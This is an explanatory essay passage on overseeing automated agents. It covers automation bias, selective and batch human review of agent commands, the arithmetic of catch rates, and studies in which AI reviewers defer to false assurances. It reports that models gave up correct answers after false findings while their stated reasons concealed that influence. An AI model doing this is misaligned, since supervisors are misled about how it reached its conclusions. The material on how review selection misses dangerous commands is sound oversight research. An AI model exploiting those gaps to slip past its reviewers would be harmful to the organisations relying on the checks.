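Most experiments on automation bias test whether people follow advice, so the evidence about needless interventions comes mainly from accidents. The operators at Three Mile Island could see that the water level was high but not what was causing it. Similarly, a programmer who stops a backup can see that free space is shrinking but not why.

The agent could tell its supervisor in a status message that it is copying the database before an upgrade, that it needs another 12 minutes, and that stopping the copy would leave the upgrade without a backup. The agent could also wait for the backup to finish before starting the upgrade, so that stopping the copy would do no harm.

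Showing what the machine is doing also helps people stop it when it is wrong. The EDPS discusses MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots had received too little information and training about MCAS, and struggled to override it in emergencies. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A display needs to show the evidence the automation is acting on as well as its purpose, because one that only reassured pilots would have been dangerous in those emergencies.

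When a human and an automated system may give conflicting instructions and there is no time to examine the evidence, the organisation has to decide in advance which one to follow. In cases like the Überlingen collision, a clear rule matters even if neither is reliably better, because following part of each plan can be worse than following either one fully.

In other cases the rule should depend on who is usually right *when the two disagree*. Suppose a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 95 per cent, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. They will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

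0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059, or 5.9 per cent of cases.

The machine is right in 0.0495 / 0.059, or about 84 per cent, of these disagreements, and the person is right in about one in six. Following the machine is therefore the better rule when someone has to act at once. If they have five minutes, they should spend them checking which answer is correct.

The two possible mistakes may also differ in severity. "Stop if either objects" is a sensible rule for deleting files, because waiting usually does little harm, but it would be dangerous for a reactor's emergency cooling.

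Airbus aircraft generally prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally given pilots more freedom to override the computer. Kahn and colleagues (2024) found risks in both approaches. They recommend that a manufacturer apply its approach consistently and explain any departure from it to existing users. A pilot who has learned one rule is likely to follow it in an emergency, even if an update has changed it.

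### Which decisions need a person

These measures take too long to apply to every action of a busy agent. It makes more sense to reserve human review for choices that are serious, irreversible, and possible for a person to judge. If a reviewer cannot tell whether a dangerous choice is right, her approval adds little, and the organisation should find better evidence or forbid the action.

Limits and undo can deal with many of the other actions. A company could let the agent delete only files it created, or keep a copy of every deleted file for 30 days. Keeping the copies on the same disk would free no space, so the company would have to store them elsewhere. Undo can't retrieve an email or private data that the agent has already sent.

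Mitchell and colleagues suggest *batch review*, in which an agent completes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This lets a person judge related changes in context, but it works only if the agent can prepare the changes without applying them.

Here is an invented example of how much time selective review could free. A programmer who answers 400 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each uses

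400 × 20 seconds = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If she instead reviews eight selected cases for 15 minutes each, she uses two hours. In 15 minutes she can find out what uses the folder, open the settings file and check for a backup, while 20 seconds is only enough to read a command and perhaps look at the folder's name.

But the more careful review helps only with the cases she sees. If the selection includes a share *s* of the dangerous commands and she catches a share *h* of those, she catches *s* × *h* of all dangerous commands. Suppose she would catch 14 per cent of dangerous commands by glancing at everything, close to the rate for Anthropic's testers, and 80 per cent of the selected ones by investigating them properly.

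| Dangerous commands selected | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| 95% | 76% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 17.5% | 14%, the same as glancing at everything |
| 2%, as if someone chose eight prompts at random | 1.6% |

Selecting which requests she reviews makes her far more effective if the selection is good, but a poor selection is worse than the tiring routine it replaced. She can't tell from her own record which kind she has. The agent produces 8,000 requests in 20 working days, and if one in 1,000 is dangerous, eight of them are. Suppose the selection includes four of these and she stops three. She has caught three quarters of the dangerous requests she saw, but five of the eight have gone through, including four that no reviewer saw.

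The selection should therefore depend more on what an action could do than on how suspicious it looks. A program that looks for alarming names would miss "cache_old", but a rule that selects every deletion without a backup would catch it. Such a rule may select 30 cases a day instead of eight. The company would then have to make more actions reversible, hire more reviewers or accept shorter reviews.

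It also needs to plant errors *before* the selection takes place. Errors planted among the eight selected cases would measure only the reviewer.

### Letting another AI do the reviewing

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read 400 requests as carefully as it reads eight. Claude Code's auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But an AI reviewer usually relies on information from other programs, and experiments in 2026 found that models can defer to false information much as people do.

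Liu and Gao asked models to judge whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes gave a false assurance, such as that the code checks a number before using it. Others gave a false alarm that a check was missing. The models could have detected both kinds of error by reading the code.

False assurances lowered models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. Models probably look for the problem an alarm raises but are less inclined to keep checking after an assurance.

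Like many of the people in earlier experiments, deepseek-chat mostly did not check the claims, although it could usually have refuted the false ones. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms.

Telling a model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances in the notes as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on one set of flawed code, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on a second, which could be due to chance. Asking it to decide before seeing the notes also did little to counter false assurances.

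A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call made the judgment with the refuted claims marked. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, the checking step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model's accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be chance.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) found a similar problem with medical images. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 images, then received a false finding. The researchers counted how often a model gave up a correct answer.

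| Model | False finding from a software tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 77% |

The newer models were much better at resisting the tool's finding, but not the supposed radiologist's. This doesn't prove they trust humans more, because the two findings also arrived in different ways. The radiologist's finding appeared in the conversation automatically, while a model saw the tool's finding only if it chose to use the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't use it in seven of its 15 cases, and leaving those out raises the rate at which it followed the tool from 20 to 38 per cent. With only 13 to 18 usable cases per model, the exact percentages are very uncertain.

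The models' stated reasons rarely showed that the false finding had influenced their answers. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the patient's diaphragm had its normal dome shape. After reading the false finding, it wrote that the dome shape was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. A human supervisor who read only the second answer would think the model had examined the image and reached its own conclusion.

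These experiments used deliberately false information, which a reviewer at work may rarely encounter, and neither tested a model that approves another agent's actions. They still give good reason for an AI reviewer to open the settings file itself rather than rely on the agent's assurance that a folder is unused. A second reviewer built on the same model as the agent could also miss the same errors as the agent, so a company needs to measure which ones they both miss.

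### What an organisation should measure

Agreement rates reveal very little about the quality of oversight. Five other measures would reveal more.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for planted errors | Insert known errors into normal work | Tests that are too easy or too familiar |
| False rejections | Have someone else re-examine a sample of refusals | Experts who disagree about the right answer |
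| Time per case | Record it separately for easy and difficult cases | Files left open while the reviewer does something else |
| Decline over a shift | Plant errors at random times for each person | Comparing different people instead of the same person early and late |
| Overlap of human and machine misses | Give both the same planted errors | Letting one see the other's answer |

*The extended hollowed mind* also proposes measuring the share of planted errors people correct, the time they spend checking, and the quality of the evidence they consult. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. If her review times fall while her approval rate stays the same, she may be losing attention or getting better at the job. The share of errors she catches would help distinguish the two.

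The overlap between the person's errors and the machine's shows how useful a second check is. If the overlap is large, the organisation would gain more from a reviewer with different evidence than from another person who reads the same screen. The organisation also has to test the person while she is using the machine.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They warn that an employer could use the data to judge individual performance, and that people may start working to improve the numbers. For example, an overseer whose manager rewards long reviews can leave a file open without reading it.
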